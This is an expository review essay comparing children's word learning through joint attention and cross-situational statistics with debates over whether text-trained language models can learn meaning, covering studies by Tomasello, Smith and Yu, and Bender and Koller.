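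Children can also shape the learning situation by pointing. Yu and his colleagues tracked the gaze of parents and toddlers as they read a picture book together. Oppenheimer reports that the toddlers' pointing did more than their parents' to organize attention and reduce uncertainty about what words meant. Yu calls this "embodied inference", meaning that children's actions help create the information they learn from. Tomasello could accept this result too, since a toddler who points at a picture is directing her parent's attention. The result shows that the child's own activity matters, but it doesn't show that she ignores what her parent has in mind.

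### Does the parent have to be looking too?

If joint attention helps mainly by getting children to look at the right thing, an infant who looks steadily at a toy while hearing its name should benefit even when the parent is looking elsewhere. *The Role of Attention in Dyadic Social Interaction* calls this the sustained attention hypothesis. Yu, Suanda and Smith tested it with 26 nine-month-olds and their parents, who wore eye trackers while they played with toys across a small table for about six minutes. The researchers counted joint attention when parent and infant looked at the same toy for more than half a second, and sustained attention when the infant looked at one toy for at least three seconds. When the infants were 12 and 15 months old, the parents marked on a checklist which words their child understood.

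Some parents named toys four times a minute and others 16 times, but this rate alone did not predict the infants' vocabularies. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the share of naming time in which the infant attended to the named toy, and separately by the share in which both infant and parent did. The measure based on the infant's sustained attention accounted for about 61 percent of the variation in vocabulary at 12 months, and the one based on joint attention for 37 percent. Adding the joint attention measure to the sustained attention one improved the prediction by less than one percentage point.

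They also separated the moments when the two kinds of attention coincided from those when only one was present:

| While the parent named the toy | Correlation with vocabulary at 12 months | Correlation at 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| Infant looked steadily and parent looked too | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Infant looked steadily without joint attention | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Both looked, but the infant only briefly | 0.09 | 0.07 |

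Joint attention may still matter as a cause of sustained attention. More than half of the infants' sustained attention during naming occurred while their parents were looking too, and Yu and Smith had found earlier that infants look at an object for longer after a parent looks at it. On this interpretation, the parent's gaze helps the child learn the word by keeping the child looking at the object.

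With only 26 infants, though, the figures are imprecise. Moments when both looked but the infant did so only briefly made up about 7 percent of naming time, so there was little data to correlate with vocabulary. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between these moments and vocabulary at 12 months is −0.30 to 0.46, which overlaps with the interval for steady looking without joint attention, 0.19 to 0.77.

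Tomasello could also object to the study's definition of joint attention, because two people can look at the same toy for half a second without being aware of each other's attention. The study compared sustained attention with simultaneous looking and did not measure mutual awareness, which is central to his theory. Researchers still disagree about how to measure joint attention. In *Capturing Joint Attention*, Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026) applied two definitions from different theories to the same recordings of 39 children and their caregivers to see how the choice of definition affects conclusions about vocabulary.

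Many studies find that social skills predict vocabulary. *Do the Eyes Have It*, a systematic review, includes one in which infants who followed gaze better at six months understood more words at 12 months and said more at 18, 21 and 24 months. In another, infants who responded better at 14 months to other people's attempts to share attention had better language at 24 months. This held even after the researchers controlled for general cognitive development, so general ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But an infant who follows gaze well will also spend more time looking at the right objects, so Smith and Yu would expect such results too.

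Rohlfing, Wrede and colleagues (2016) argue in *An Alternative to Mapping a Word onto a Concept in Language Acquisition* that attention, even to the right object, is not enough for a child to learn a word. Children can look at a thing, hear its name and still not remember the connection if the naming isn't part of something they are doing with someone. A child learns "binky" because people say it again and again while soothing her. They see joint attention as a step towards a shared goal, such as soothing the child. They cite a study in which mothers repeatedly described the same poster to infants of 12 to 13 months, who came to point more and start more exchanges than infants in a comparison group. But repetition also makes a scene easier to remember, so the study fits Smith and Yu's view about as well.

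### New to whom?

The two sides have argued most directly over *The role of discourse novelty in early word learning* (Akhtar, Carpenter and Tomasello, 1996). In its first study, two-year-olds and two adults played with three objects that had no familiar name. These objects then went into a clear box with a fourth that was new to everyone. The adults got excited about the contents of the box and said a new word, which the children learned as a name for the fourth object.

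The second study tested whether the fourth object had caught the children's attention simply because they hadn't seen it before. This time the children played with it while the adults were away, so when the adults came back and said the new word, the object was new only to the adults. The children still learned the word for it. Akhtar and colleagues concluded that two-year-olds expect people to talk about what is new, and that they judge this from the speaker's point of view. Moll, Koring and colleagues (2006) interpret the result the same way, and describe related evidence that two-year-olds ask a parent for help differently depending on whether the parent saw where something went.

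Samuelson and Smith (1998), in *Memory and attention make smart word learning*, offered a simpler explanation. The adults' departure changed the children's situation as well as what the adults knew. People remember things together with the setting where they met them. For example, someone who has studied the word "jam" next to "strawberry" recognizes it less well next to "traffic". The children had met three of the objects with the adults present and the fourth without them. When the adults returned, the fourth object therefore stood out, and it might have drawn the children's attention just as they heard the word.

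Samuelson and Smith then repeated the procedure with 48 children between 18 and 28 months old, but set the fourth object apart with a non-social change of setting. Their results were similar to those of Akhtar and colleagues, and they concluded that seemingly smart word learning may come from ordinary, "dumb" memory and attention. The experiment shows that children can learn a word this way without a difference in what the adult has seen, but not that the children in the 1996 study ignored such a difference.

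Diesendruck, Markson and colleagues (2004), in *Two-year-olds' sensitivity to speakers' intent*, pointed out that if any change that highlights an object is enough, how the change comes about shouldn't matter. They tested this with 72 two-year-olds. The children attached the word to the highlighted object when the change of setting was intentional, but not when it was accidental or when the speaker didn't know what had happened beforehand. Diesendruck and colleagues argue that a change of setting helps only if children think it is relevant to what the speaker means. Since Samuelson and Smith's change was part of the adults' game, the children in that experiment could also have been thinking about the speaker.

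This is a strong reply to the claim that anything eye-catching is enough, but it doesn't rule out every explanation based on memory. An adult who deliberately moves an object may hold a child's attention better than an accident does. A different speaker also changes the setting for the child. Knabe and Vlach (2023) found that children associate words with the people and scenes around them and can use these associations to match words to objects. If children remember who was there, a speaker who wasn't there may be less likely to remind them of the object.

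To test the effect of novelty by itself, Bleijlevens and Behne (2024) gave children and adults a new word and two unfamiliar objects, one of which they had already seen. Both groups chose at random. But in another experiment, three- and four-year-olds preferred the newest object both when they heard a new word and when they saw a new action. Children may therefore prefer novel objects, but not reliably enough to explain all the results.

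Tomasello and Haberl tested infants of 12 and 18 months without using a new word. An adult looked towards three objects and said, "Wow! Cool! Can you give it to me?" The infants assumed she wanted the one that was new to her. This suggests that some sensitivity to other people's experience appears early enough to help with first words. But the infants had also encountered that object in different circumstances from the other two, so Samuelson and Smith's explanation could apply here too.

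### Adults who watched muted videos

Other critics doubt that learners keep track of word statistics at all. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) muted 288 forty-second video clips of parents talking to infants and added a beep where the parent had said a particular common word. They then asked 37 adults to guess the word. At least half of the viewers guessed correctly for only 7 percent of the clips, and these easy clips were all for nouns. Fewer than a third did for 90 percent of the clips, the hard ones. Twelve children aged three to five did a shorter version and got 53 percent right on the easy clips and 22 percent on the hard ones.

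The viewers could see where parents looked and pointed, so these results also count against the view that gaze and gestures usually make a word's meaning obvious. But the viewers lacked the routines that a child has shared with her parents for months, which Tomasello thinks are crucial. They also watched from outside the interaction, while the infant might have had one toy filling most of her view.

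In a second experiment, 64 more adults saw five clips for each word. An invented word replaced the beep ("vash" stood for "shoe", for example) so that viewers could combine what they learned from different clips. For some viewers, one of the five clips was easy. The position of that clip strongly affected their final answers, which should not have happened if they were adding up evidence. When the easy clip came first, 66 percent of guesses were right immediately and 37 percent of final answers were right. When it came third or last, only 9 or 10 percent of final answers were right. Viewers who saw only hard clips did not improve.

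A wrong first guess seemed to make later guesses less accurate. In a third experiment, some viewers took a break of one to three days before seeing an easy final clip. They guessed correctly 47 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for viewers who had no break, perhaps because the break had let them forget their earlier mistakes.

In *Propose but verify*, Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013) argue that a learner makes one guess about a word's meaning, remembers only that guess, and checks it the next time she hears the word. She keeps the guess if it fits and makes a new one if it doesn't. In their first experiment, 15 students heard 12 invented words five times each and chose among five pictures each time. If "zud" meant "bear", one of the pictures was always a bear. A student who wrongly chose a door but remembered the other pictures should have done better than chance the next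 time she heard "zud". But after a wrong guess, students chose correctly only about one time in five, which is chance, and they didn't look at the correct picture more than at the others. Trueswell and colleagues came to the same conclusion when they reduced the number of pictures to as few as two.

The students nevertheless improved as a group, which can happen without anyone counting pairings. If everyone guessed randomly among five pictures and kept a guess only when it was right, 20 percent would know the word after one round, 36 percent after two and 67 percent after five. The students did worse than this because they sometimes forgot even their right guesses. Smith and Yu's infants could have learned in a similar way, since a test at the end of training can't show what they remembered along the way.

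Most of this evidence comes from adults who had to choose an answer, which might have encouraged them to commit to a single guess. Medina and colleagues checked this by asking some viewers to answer only during the second half of the experiment, and found no difference. The question is still open after the many experiments reviewed in *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues, 2023).

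Whichever side is right, the result won't decide between Tomasello and his rivals, because a child could keep a single guess and base it on what she thinks the speaker means. Medina and colleagues think that learners consider only a few meanings to begin with, and suggest "newsworthiness" as one of the things that narrows the choice. This suggestion is close to what Akhtar and colleagues concluded about two-year-olds.

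### A worked example

Suppose a child sees a ball, a cup and a spoon, and hears a new word. Later she sees a ball, a cup and a shoe, and hears the word again. If the word names one thing that was present both times, counting narrows the candidates to the ball and the cup. Without further information, such as help from the speaker, each has a probability of 1/2.

Now suppose that speakers look at the thing they are naming 80 percent of the time, and at each of the other two objects 10 percent of the time. The speaker looks at the cup on both occasions. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the word means "cup", and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it means "ball". The probability that it means "cup" is therefore

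0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01) ≈ 98.5 percent.

This calculation is the same whether the child understands why people look at things or has only noticed that words tend to go with whatever the speaker is looking at. We therefore can't tell which kind of learner she is from her success with gaze alone.

The example also depended on the referent being present, which it often isn't in real conversation. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used an AI model to estimate how many utterances in video from children's head cameras referred to something visible. The estimate was about 10 percent, though a comparison with human ratings suggested that the true figure was nearer 16 percent.

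Suppose only 10 of 100 uses of "cup" are about a visible cup. During the other 90, a cup happens to be in view 5 percent of the time. A table is in view 40 percent of the time, whatever people are saying.

| | Cup | Table |
|---|---|---|
| In view during the 10 uses about a visible cup | 10 | 4 |
| In view during the other 90 uses | 4.5 | 36 |
| Total | 14.5 | 40 |
| Expected by chance in 100 uses | 5 | 40 |
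| Total divided by chance | 2.9 | 1 |

A child who relied on raw counts would conclude that "cup" means "table". She can avoid this mistake by dividing each count by the count expected by chance, which gives 2.9 for the cup and 1 for the table. To do this, she needs to know how often cups and tables are around in general, but nothing about the speaker. She could also consider only the 10 uses about a visible cup, where the cup is present in all 10 and the table in 4. She would then have to recognize which uses those are, and the speaker's gaze, gestures and current activity could help her.

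A child who keeps only one guess has a similar problem. If she checks only whether the object is present, then when she next hears the word she will keep the guess "table" 40 percent of the time, but the correct guess only 14.5 percent of the time. She would benefit even more from recognizing when the speaker is talking about something in view.

### Models that use both kinds of information

Since social information and repeated pairing can each make up for weaknesses in the other, some researchers have built computer models that use both. In 2007, Yu and Dana Ballard treated word learning as a translation problem, with words as one language and objects as the other. Their model learned better when it also used social cues, such as which objects the mother and child were attending to.

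Michael Frank, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum went further in 2009 by including the speaker's intention in their model. The learner faces a circular problem. Knowing what words mean would help her work out what a speaker is talking about, and knowing what the speaker is talking about would help her work out what the words mean. The model solves both problems together. It compares possible lexicons, which are lists of words paired with objects, by how well each explains everything the learner has seen and heard:

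P(*L* | data) ∝ P(*L*) × ∏ₛ Σᵢ P(*W*ₛ | *i*, *L*) P(*i* | *O*ₛ)

Here *L* is a lexicon, *O*ₛ the objects in situation *s*, *W*ₛ the words spoken there, and *i* a set of objects the speaker might intend to talk about. P(*L*) is higher for smaller lexicons, which discourages the learner from pairing every word with an object. For each situation, the model adds up the probability of the words under every possible intention, so the learner doesn't have to be told which one is right. It then multiplies the results across situations to combine the evidence. The model also allows for words like "look" that don't refer to any object. Information about gaze can enter through P(*i* | *O*ₛ), as in the 80 percent rule for the cup.

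Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum tested the model on recordings of mothers playing with infants, and it found more precise pairings than the models they compared it with. It could also explain why children tend to take a new word as the name of an object they have no name for. A speaker who meant a ball would probably have said "ball", so an unfamiliar word suggests she meant something else.

Models of this period worked from lists of objects, such as "ball, shoe", usually prepared by people, which removed much of the clutter that a child has to deal with. Networks trained on head-camera video now avoid this shortcut. The 2009 model also defines "intention" narrowly, as an unknown set of objects, which leaves out what the speaker knows, wants or shares with the child. The model shows that it helps to assume that speakers are talking about something in particular, which is a much smaller assumption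 than Tomasello's.

To separate the two views, researchers need situations in which a child sees the same things and attends to them equally, but has reason to think the speaker means something different. Nurmsoo and Bloom (2008), in *Preschoolers' Perspective Taking in Word Learning*, came close to this with children between two and four. Each child could see two new objects, but the adult could see only one. The adult looked at the object they could both see and said either "There's the [new word]!" or "Where's the [new word]?" If children connect a word with whatever the speaker looks at, the two sentences should have the same effect. But someone who asks where a thing is probably can't see it, so a child who understands this should respond to the question by choosing the object the adult can't see. The children chose the object the adult could see more often after "There's" than after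 "Where's", though only the older ones interpreted both sentences correctly more often than chance. However, a child who had learned how people use "where" might choose correctly without thinking much about what this adult could see.

The views also differ on what a partner should add. Suppose one infant looks steadily at a toy because it lights up as a loudspeaker names it, and another looks at it for just as long because a parent is showing it to her. If sustained attention and pairing are enough, both should learn the word equally well. Tomasello would expect the second infant to learn more, and especially to be more likely to use the word later to direct someone else's attention.

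Evidence that two-year-olds consider a speaker's intentions doesn't refute Smith and Yu's account of first words, because they suggest that simple associations could prepare the way for the faster, more sophisticated learning of older children. The most useful test would therefore give 12-month-olds a new word when one object dominates their view but the speaker has reason to be talking about another.

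## The case that learning from text is a different kind of learning

Tomasello and his rivals disagree about how a child connects a word with the right thing, but on both views the child needs things to connect words with. A model pre-trained only on text has no access to the things words refer to, so it must learn in some other way. Hardly anyone denies this, but people disagree about whether such a model can learn what words mean.

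The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument that a language model can't learn meaning from text alone. Their paper followed a long Twitter discussion in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) bases its argument about natural language understanding (NLU) on a definition of meaning. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Bender and Koller represent it as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intention that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding an utterance means getting from *e* to *i*.

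A listener works out what a speaker intends by combining the conventional meaning of an expression, which stays the same from one use to the next, with what she knows about the speaker and the situation. When the father washing the doll asks "Where's the sponge?", the conventional meaning is a question about where the sponge is, but he probably intends his daughter to pass it to him. Bender and Koller agree with Tomasello on this. They also claim that a system trained only on form can learn neither the conventional meanings nor the intentions.

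To show why, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands and typing messages to each other over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns. After a while it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" to messages with similar words, so it sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it would need to know what sticks and bears are. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!"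 when Bender and Koller typed in a similar plea.

A was happy with the octopus's reply about the catapult because she assumed that her correspondent meant something by it, as people who write English normally do. She worked out a meaning for the words herself. Anyone who chats with a language model may do the same, so a satisfying conversation is weak evidence that the model understands.

### The argument, premise by premise

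Without the octopus, the argument looks like this:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what speakers intend to communicate with it, and these intentions concern things outside language.
2. A language model receives only form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information for a learner to work out how it relates to things outside language.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

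This argument infers what a learner can come to know from the kind of input it receives. It does not depend on the data gap, because the octopus in the thought experiment can listen for an unlimited time.

The definition of meaning in premise 1 suits words like "ball" and "sponge". Philosophers who think that a word gets much of its meaning from its relations to other words would reject the definition, and therefore the argument. A text-only model also does encounter the referents of a few words. For example, its training text contains many commas, some of them next to the word "comma".

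Premise 2 is true by definition, since Bender and Koller use the term "language model" only for systems trained solely to predict text. This definition covers GPT-3's pre-training but excludes most current products. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, or from conversations with a record of whether the speakers understood each other. Human-preference data also contain some information about whether an answer gave people what they wanted.

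The rest of the argument depends on premise 3, that text doesn't contain enough information. Bender and Koller support it with two more thought experiments. In one, a model reads all the well-formed Java code on GitHub without seeing any program run, and then has to give a program's output. In the other, a model reads English text and separately looks at a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many of the dogs in a photograph are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, but they think the unfairness supports their argument because it comes from what the training data lack.

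A variation on the octopus story shows why. Suppose that on another pair of islands people use "coconut" for ropes and "rope" for coconuts, and have swapped enough other words, such as "eat" and "tie", that everything they say is still true. Their messages could match A's and B's letter for letter, and the octopus would have no way to tell which pair it was listening to. But one photograph labelled "coconut" would let it tell, and would also help it with many of the words that go with coconuts. So premise 3 is right about text alone, but a learner may need very little besides text.

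Text can also supply some of what seems to be missing. People pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. They agreed that a model could learn from these if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. Ordinary prose contains similar evidence. If a character in a novel says "It's cold in here" and her guest gets up to shut the window, the reader learns both what she said and what she wanted. The objection that the sentence about the guest is only more form would apply equally to a unit test.

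Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour has fared badly. They expected the octopus to give itself away eventually, because people keep finding new things to say and it would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But a network that generalizes doesn't have to memorize replies. Current models readily suggest what someone with two sticks should do when a bear attacks. These models aren't a clean test, because they have usually learned from images and human feedback as well as text, but their predecessors had learned mostly from text when they began to answer such questions sensibly.

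Success of this kind might not persuade Bender and Koller. When they wrote, researchers had begun to train translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences to link them. Bender and Koller said that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could likewise say that giving good advice on bears doesn't require understanding, and then no conversation could count against the argument. But the octopus certainly can't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

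Bender and Koller also appeal to research on children, including the studies by Baldwin and by Tomasello and Farrar, and to reports that children pick up little of a foreign language from television. They conclude that children don't learn meaning from form alone and that "we should not expect machines to do so either". The television studies are odd evidence for this, because television offers more than form: it shows things while people talk about them. If children fail to learn from it, they must be missing something else, presumably a partner who responds to them. That would support Tomasello's view of children, but it wouldn't show that a machine needs pictures to go with its words.

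### Adding the world in steps

In the same year, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues published *Experience Grounds Language*, which Bender and Koller cite with approval, and described what a learner might need beyond text. They distinguished five "world scopes". Computational linguists had started in the first, small and carefully prepared collections of text, and then moved to the second, text from the whole internet. The third adds sights and sounds, the fourth lets the learner act on things and find out what happens, and the fifth adds interaction with other people. Bisk and colleagues argued that nobody can learn a language from the radio, from television or alone.

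The leading language models of 2020 were in the second scope. Gemini 3 Pro is in the third, and training on users' chats and ratings takes it a little way into the fifth. The argument is mainly about input, with the prediction that a model will lack some abilities until its input widens. We can't tell from the list of scopes which abilities those are, and models have gained many abilities that looked out of reach in 2020 while still learning mostly from text.

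### What children know about "more"

In *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions* (2024), Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke argue that children and language models acquire different kinds of linguistic knowledge. In their account, which is close to Tomasello's, a child learns language in exchanges where people want things from each other, so her knowledge links the forms of language to their meanings and communicative functions. A language model's knowledge, they say, is about the distribution of forms, that is, which words or pieces of words occur near which others.

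A child at the table uses "More \_\_" to get more milk or more grapes. A model learns that "more" often comes before "milk" and "grapes". It also learns that in stories a parent tends to fill the cup afterwards, so the text includes some information about what the phrase is used for. But the model has never used the phrase to get food or drink.

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, and functional competence is using language to accomplish goals in the world. Beuls and Van Eecke can accept that models have excellent formal competence, but they object that the models' knowledge isn't organized around what people use language to do.

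Beuls and Van Eecke blame this for several weaknesses in the models, including their need for enormous amounts of data, their limited ability to reason as people do, and their tendency to pick up biases. The need for data remains. Reasoning has improved a great deal since 2024, but developers have also changed how they train models, for instance by rewarding correct answers, so the improvement doesn't show that text was enough. Beuls and Van Eecke have also built artificial agents that learn through interaction, which tests their claim more directly than listing the faults of existing models.

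### Learners who make their own opportunities

The psychologist Caroline Rowland and colleagues think children learn language faster than AI because of how they learn from information, rather than how much of it they get. They set out this framework in *Constructing language* (2025), and their institute, the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes it in *Brains over Bots* (2025). A baby who learns to crawl can reach a new toy, and one who learns to point can get someone to talk about it. Each new skill changes what the child can learn from next, whereas a model in pre-training learns from whatever text it is given.

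The institute illustrates children's advantage by saying that someone who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. If the comparison is with GPT-3's 500 billion tokens, that works out at about 5.4 million words a year, well inside Frank's range for what children hear. This figure measures input, so it shows that children need fewer words, but not whether this is because they learn actively or because each word comes with so much else. Rowland and colleagues mention that children get coordinated signals from several senses at once. That is a difference in what children receive, so even their account isn't purely about how children learn.

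Other researchers think that infants begin much as a network does. Cusack and colleagues proposed in 2024 that newborns' helplessness gives them time to learn. Newborns' brains already process sights and sounds fairly well, and the researchers suggest that infants spend their first months building general knowledge from what they perceive, without yet connecting it to action. Cusack and colleagues compare this to the pre-training of a foundation model, a large network that developers later adapt to many tasks.

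In *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, a 2025 reply, Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu accept that infants learn from statistical regularities but deny that this is a separate first stage of learning. Newborns seek eye contact, and within weeks they cry to bring someone to them. Between two and five months, they start making sounds specifically to get adults to respond, and the responses help their speech sounds mature. Infants who babble to get a response are partly choosing what they hear next.

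If a passive period helps infants learn, as Cusack proposes, those who start moving early should be at a disadvantage. Zettersten and colleagues point out that early walkers, if anything, develop language earlier. This is evidence against Cusack's proposal, but it is only a correlation, and some children may simply develop faster in every way. They also say that infants rarely set out to learn words and instead want to communicate. That would explain why early words include "bye-bye" and "uh-oh", which are part of social routines and don't name anything.

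Their objection applies to foundation models in general, so adding pictures to the text wouldn't answer it. A network trained passively on video would still have no goals and no control over its input. The objection is weaker against reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the consequences of its own answers, although developers usually still choose the tasks it trains on.

### What Tomasello says about artificial agents

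Tomasello himself also focuses on agency. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he suggests that people who want AI models to be more human-like should study how biological agents evolved. He thinks the species leading to humans acquired a series of increasingly complex "agentive architectures". Humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language.

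His *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) describes an agent as a feedback control system that has a goal, decides how to pursue it in the current situation, and checks whether what it is doing works. *The Evolution of Agency* lists four types of agency. Early vertebrates had goal-directed agency, early mammals added intentional agency, early apes added rational agency, and early humans added shared agency.

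Two people carrying a table together form what Tomasello calls a joint agency, the simplest kind of shared agency. According to *Shared Intentionality* (2025), their goal must be part of their common ground, the knowledge they both know they share. Each has a role, and they communicate to help each other, as when one warns the other about a step. If one walks off after agreeing to help, the other has a right to complain.

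On this view, people who already have goals and can share them use language to coordinate. Developers of language models have worked in the opposite order, starting with text and then training the model to carry out tasks. Tomasello's account implies that, to become more human-like, such a model would need to pursue goals and monitor its own actions, and then form joint goals with a partner.

Models already do some of this. An AI agent repairing a program can run a test, read the error message, change the code and run the test again, which fits Tomasello's description of feedback control fairly well. It is less clear whether the agent and its user have a joint goal or the agent is only following instructions. Users' complaints when an agent leaves a job half done are weak evidence of a joint goal, because people also complain about machines that have no goals, such as printers.

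The mathematician David Mumford also thinks that models need agency next. In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, Mumford (2026) argues that to do the work of human employees, they will have to collaborate with people and act in the real world. He doubts that they even understand the phrase "real world", since they have no senses and have read about vast numbers of imaginary worlds. This is a good question to ask about a text-only model, because a single sentence about a dragon or a giraffe doesn't show whether the animal exists. Still, novels and zoology textbooks differ in many ways that a model could learn, and children also have to learn, partly from what people tell them, which of the animals in their picture books are real.

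Tomasello's proposal depends on his explanation of the human case, and he acknowledges that some researchers dispute part of it. They believe that great apes also engage in joint attention and form joint agencies. He replies that it would then be unclear why apes haven't created human-like culture. If these researchers are right, it would also follow that shared agency isn't enough for language. Even if language evolved as a tool for shared agents, engineers don't have to repeat the steps of evolution. Tomasello is describing a way to make AI more like us, which is a separate question from what it takes to learn English.

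### Gopnik's view of models as a cultural technology

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a model is a good or bad version of a child. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that people should see large models as tools for using information that other people have accumulated. One of her co-authors, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explains that whatever passes from one mind to another has to take some external form on the way, such as speech or a diagram, and that a cultural technology changes how this happens, as writing and printing did. Shalizi (2025) describes language models more as a new form of information retrieval than as minds.

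Gopnik explains the idea with the folk tale of stone soup, one of three stories in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026). Travellers promise to make soup from nothing but a stone, then persuade the villagers to improve it with carrots, onions and meat. The soup is delicious, and everyone admires the stone. In Gopnik's version, the stone is the learning algorithm, and the other ingredients are all the text people have written and the feedback they have given.

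This claim is about what kind of thing a model is, so finding that a model had perfect command of English would not refute it. It also changes the comparison with children. A child also gets her words from other people, which Tomasello calls cultural learning, but she then uses "sponge" for her own purposes and may later teach it to someone else or make up a better word.

The weakness of this view is that something can be both a cultural technology and an agent. Unlike a printed manual, a language model can repair a program by itself. Goddu, Noë and Thompson go further in *LLMs don't know anything*. They object to treating language models as agents at all, on the grounds that language models are models, and they deny that these systems have any knowledge. That is the strongest claim about competence in this debate. It requires an account of agency that excludes an AI agent that pursues a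 task and corrects its own mistakes, and Tomasello's account of agents as feedback systems doesn't obviously exclude one.

### Does every learner need what children need?

Even if all these accounts of children are right, it doesn't follow that a machine has to learn language as children do. People normally learn chess from other people, but Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned it by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. Language is harder to learn alone. AlphaZero could determine who had won from the rules of chess, but the meaning of "sponge" depends entirely on how English speakers use the word, so any learner of English needs information that comes from its speakers. Joint attention gives a child access to that information, and text provides at least some of it.

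Applying the child studies to language models therefore requires a further premise. Bender and Koller's is that text lacks the necessary information. If this is true, it would be true even if children could learn language from the radio, so the child studies add little support for it. The premise supports the narrow conclusion that a system trained only on text can't connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. It doesn't show that the system can't work out what someone who writes about coconuts wants, and it doesn't apply to a model that has seen labelled pictures of them.

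Another way to fill the gap is to make the way of learning part of what it means to know a language. If understanding "sponge" requires having shared attention to sponges with someone, no text-trained model understands it. But that conclusion follows from the definition, whatever the model can do. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object to a similar shortcut. They think that dismissing models as "just next-token predictors" needs further justification. Predicting the next word can take a lot of knowledge. A network predicting what the guest in the novel will do after "It's cold in here" would do better if it could infer what the speaker wanted.

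The claims about process still hold because they don't depend on any such premise. Children choose much of what they learn from and pre-trained models don't, which would be true even if both ended up knowing the same things. Tomasello's advice on making AI more human-like doesn't depend on that premise either.

Rowland and colleagues' view also suggests a more modest claim. Perhaps a machine trained on trillions of words can do without sights, actions and partners, but one trained on only as many words as a child hears needs some of these things too. The claim would be wrong if a network could learn to talk as well as a three-year-old from 30 million words of transcripts. It would gain support if the same network did much better once it could also see what the words referred to, or had a partner who responded to it.

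## The case that text carries most of what a learner needs

Language models trained only on text write grammatical English without ever having looked at an object together with someone, so joint attention can't be necessary for every learner of grammar. The cognitive scientists Pablo Contreras Kallens, Ross Deans Kristensen-McLachlan and Morten Christiansen argued in 2023 that language models had also shown that a learner can acquire human-like grammar with none built in, though they thought the models still had clear weaknesses with meaning and context.

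### What the models' success shows

Few people expected language models to learn so much from text. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald tell the history in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026). In 1957 Chomsky contrasted "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical, with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which isn't. Probably neither had ever occurred in English, so he argued that any statistical model would treat them as equally unlikely. As late as 2011, one of the best networks of the time was still producing nonsense such as "consistent street forests".

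Researchers test models on pairs like "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would prefer "is". Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability every time the subject was plural and 79 percent of the time when it was singular. People get about 85 percent right on such sentences.

GPT-2's training data may have included many similar sentences. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues therefore trained networks on English-like text in which the subject always stood right next to its verb. This text fitted both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the noun just before it. When the networks were tested on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, they made the verb agree with its subject, as people do.

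These results refute the claim that no learner could learn this much from text. They also weaken any argument that children must use joint attention to learn grammar because there is no other way, but they don't show how children learn grammar.

Futrell and Mahowald think we can still learn something about people from the models. They cite vision research in which networks built to recognize objects developed edge detectors like those in animals' brains. They explain that a hard problem has few good solutions, so systems that solve it tend to resemble each other. If that is true of language, children and models may end up with similar knowledge, even if they acquire it differently. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models need far more data and learn things in a different order. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*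 that small models trained on child-sized amounts of text generally fall short of people on tests of grammar.

Models trained on text alone also learned grammar more readily than they learned to converse. The psychologist Gary Lupyan points out in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that models trained only to predict text are poor at conversation, however much information they have learned. The public took little interest in GPT-3 until OpenAI trained it further and released the result as ChatGPT.

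### How much of a word's meaning lies in other words

A child could meet a dozen aunts without learning what "aunt" means, because she has to connect the word with "sister" and "parent". "Tuesday" depends on "Monday" and "week", and there are no unicorns to look at. Philosophers call a word's or concept's place in a network of related words or concepts its conceptual role, and some think this role makes up most of its meaning.

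Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this idea to language models in 2022. They argued that conceptual roles depend on how a system's internal states relate to one another. If so, we have to examine those relations to find out whether a model has meanings, because we can't tell from its training data. Piantadosi and Hill therefore reject Bender and Koller's inference from a model's input to what it can know.

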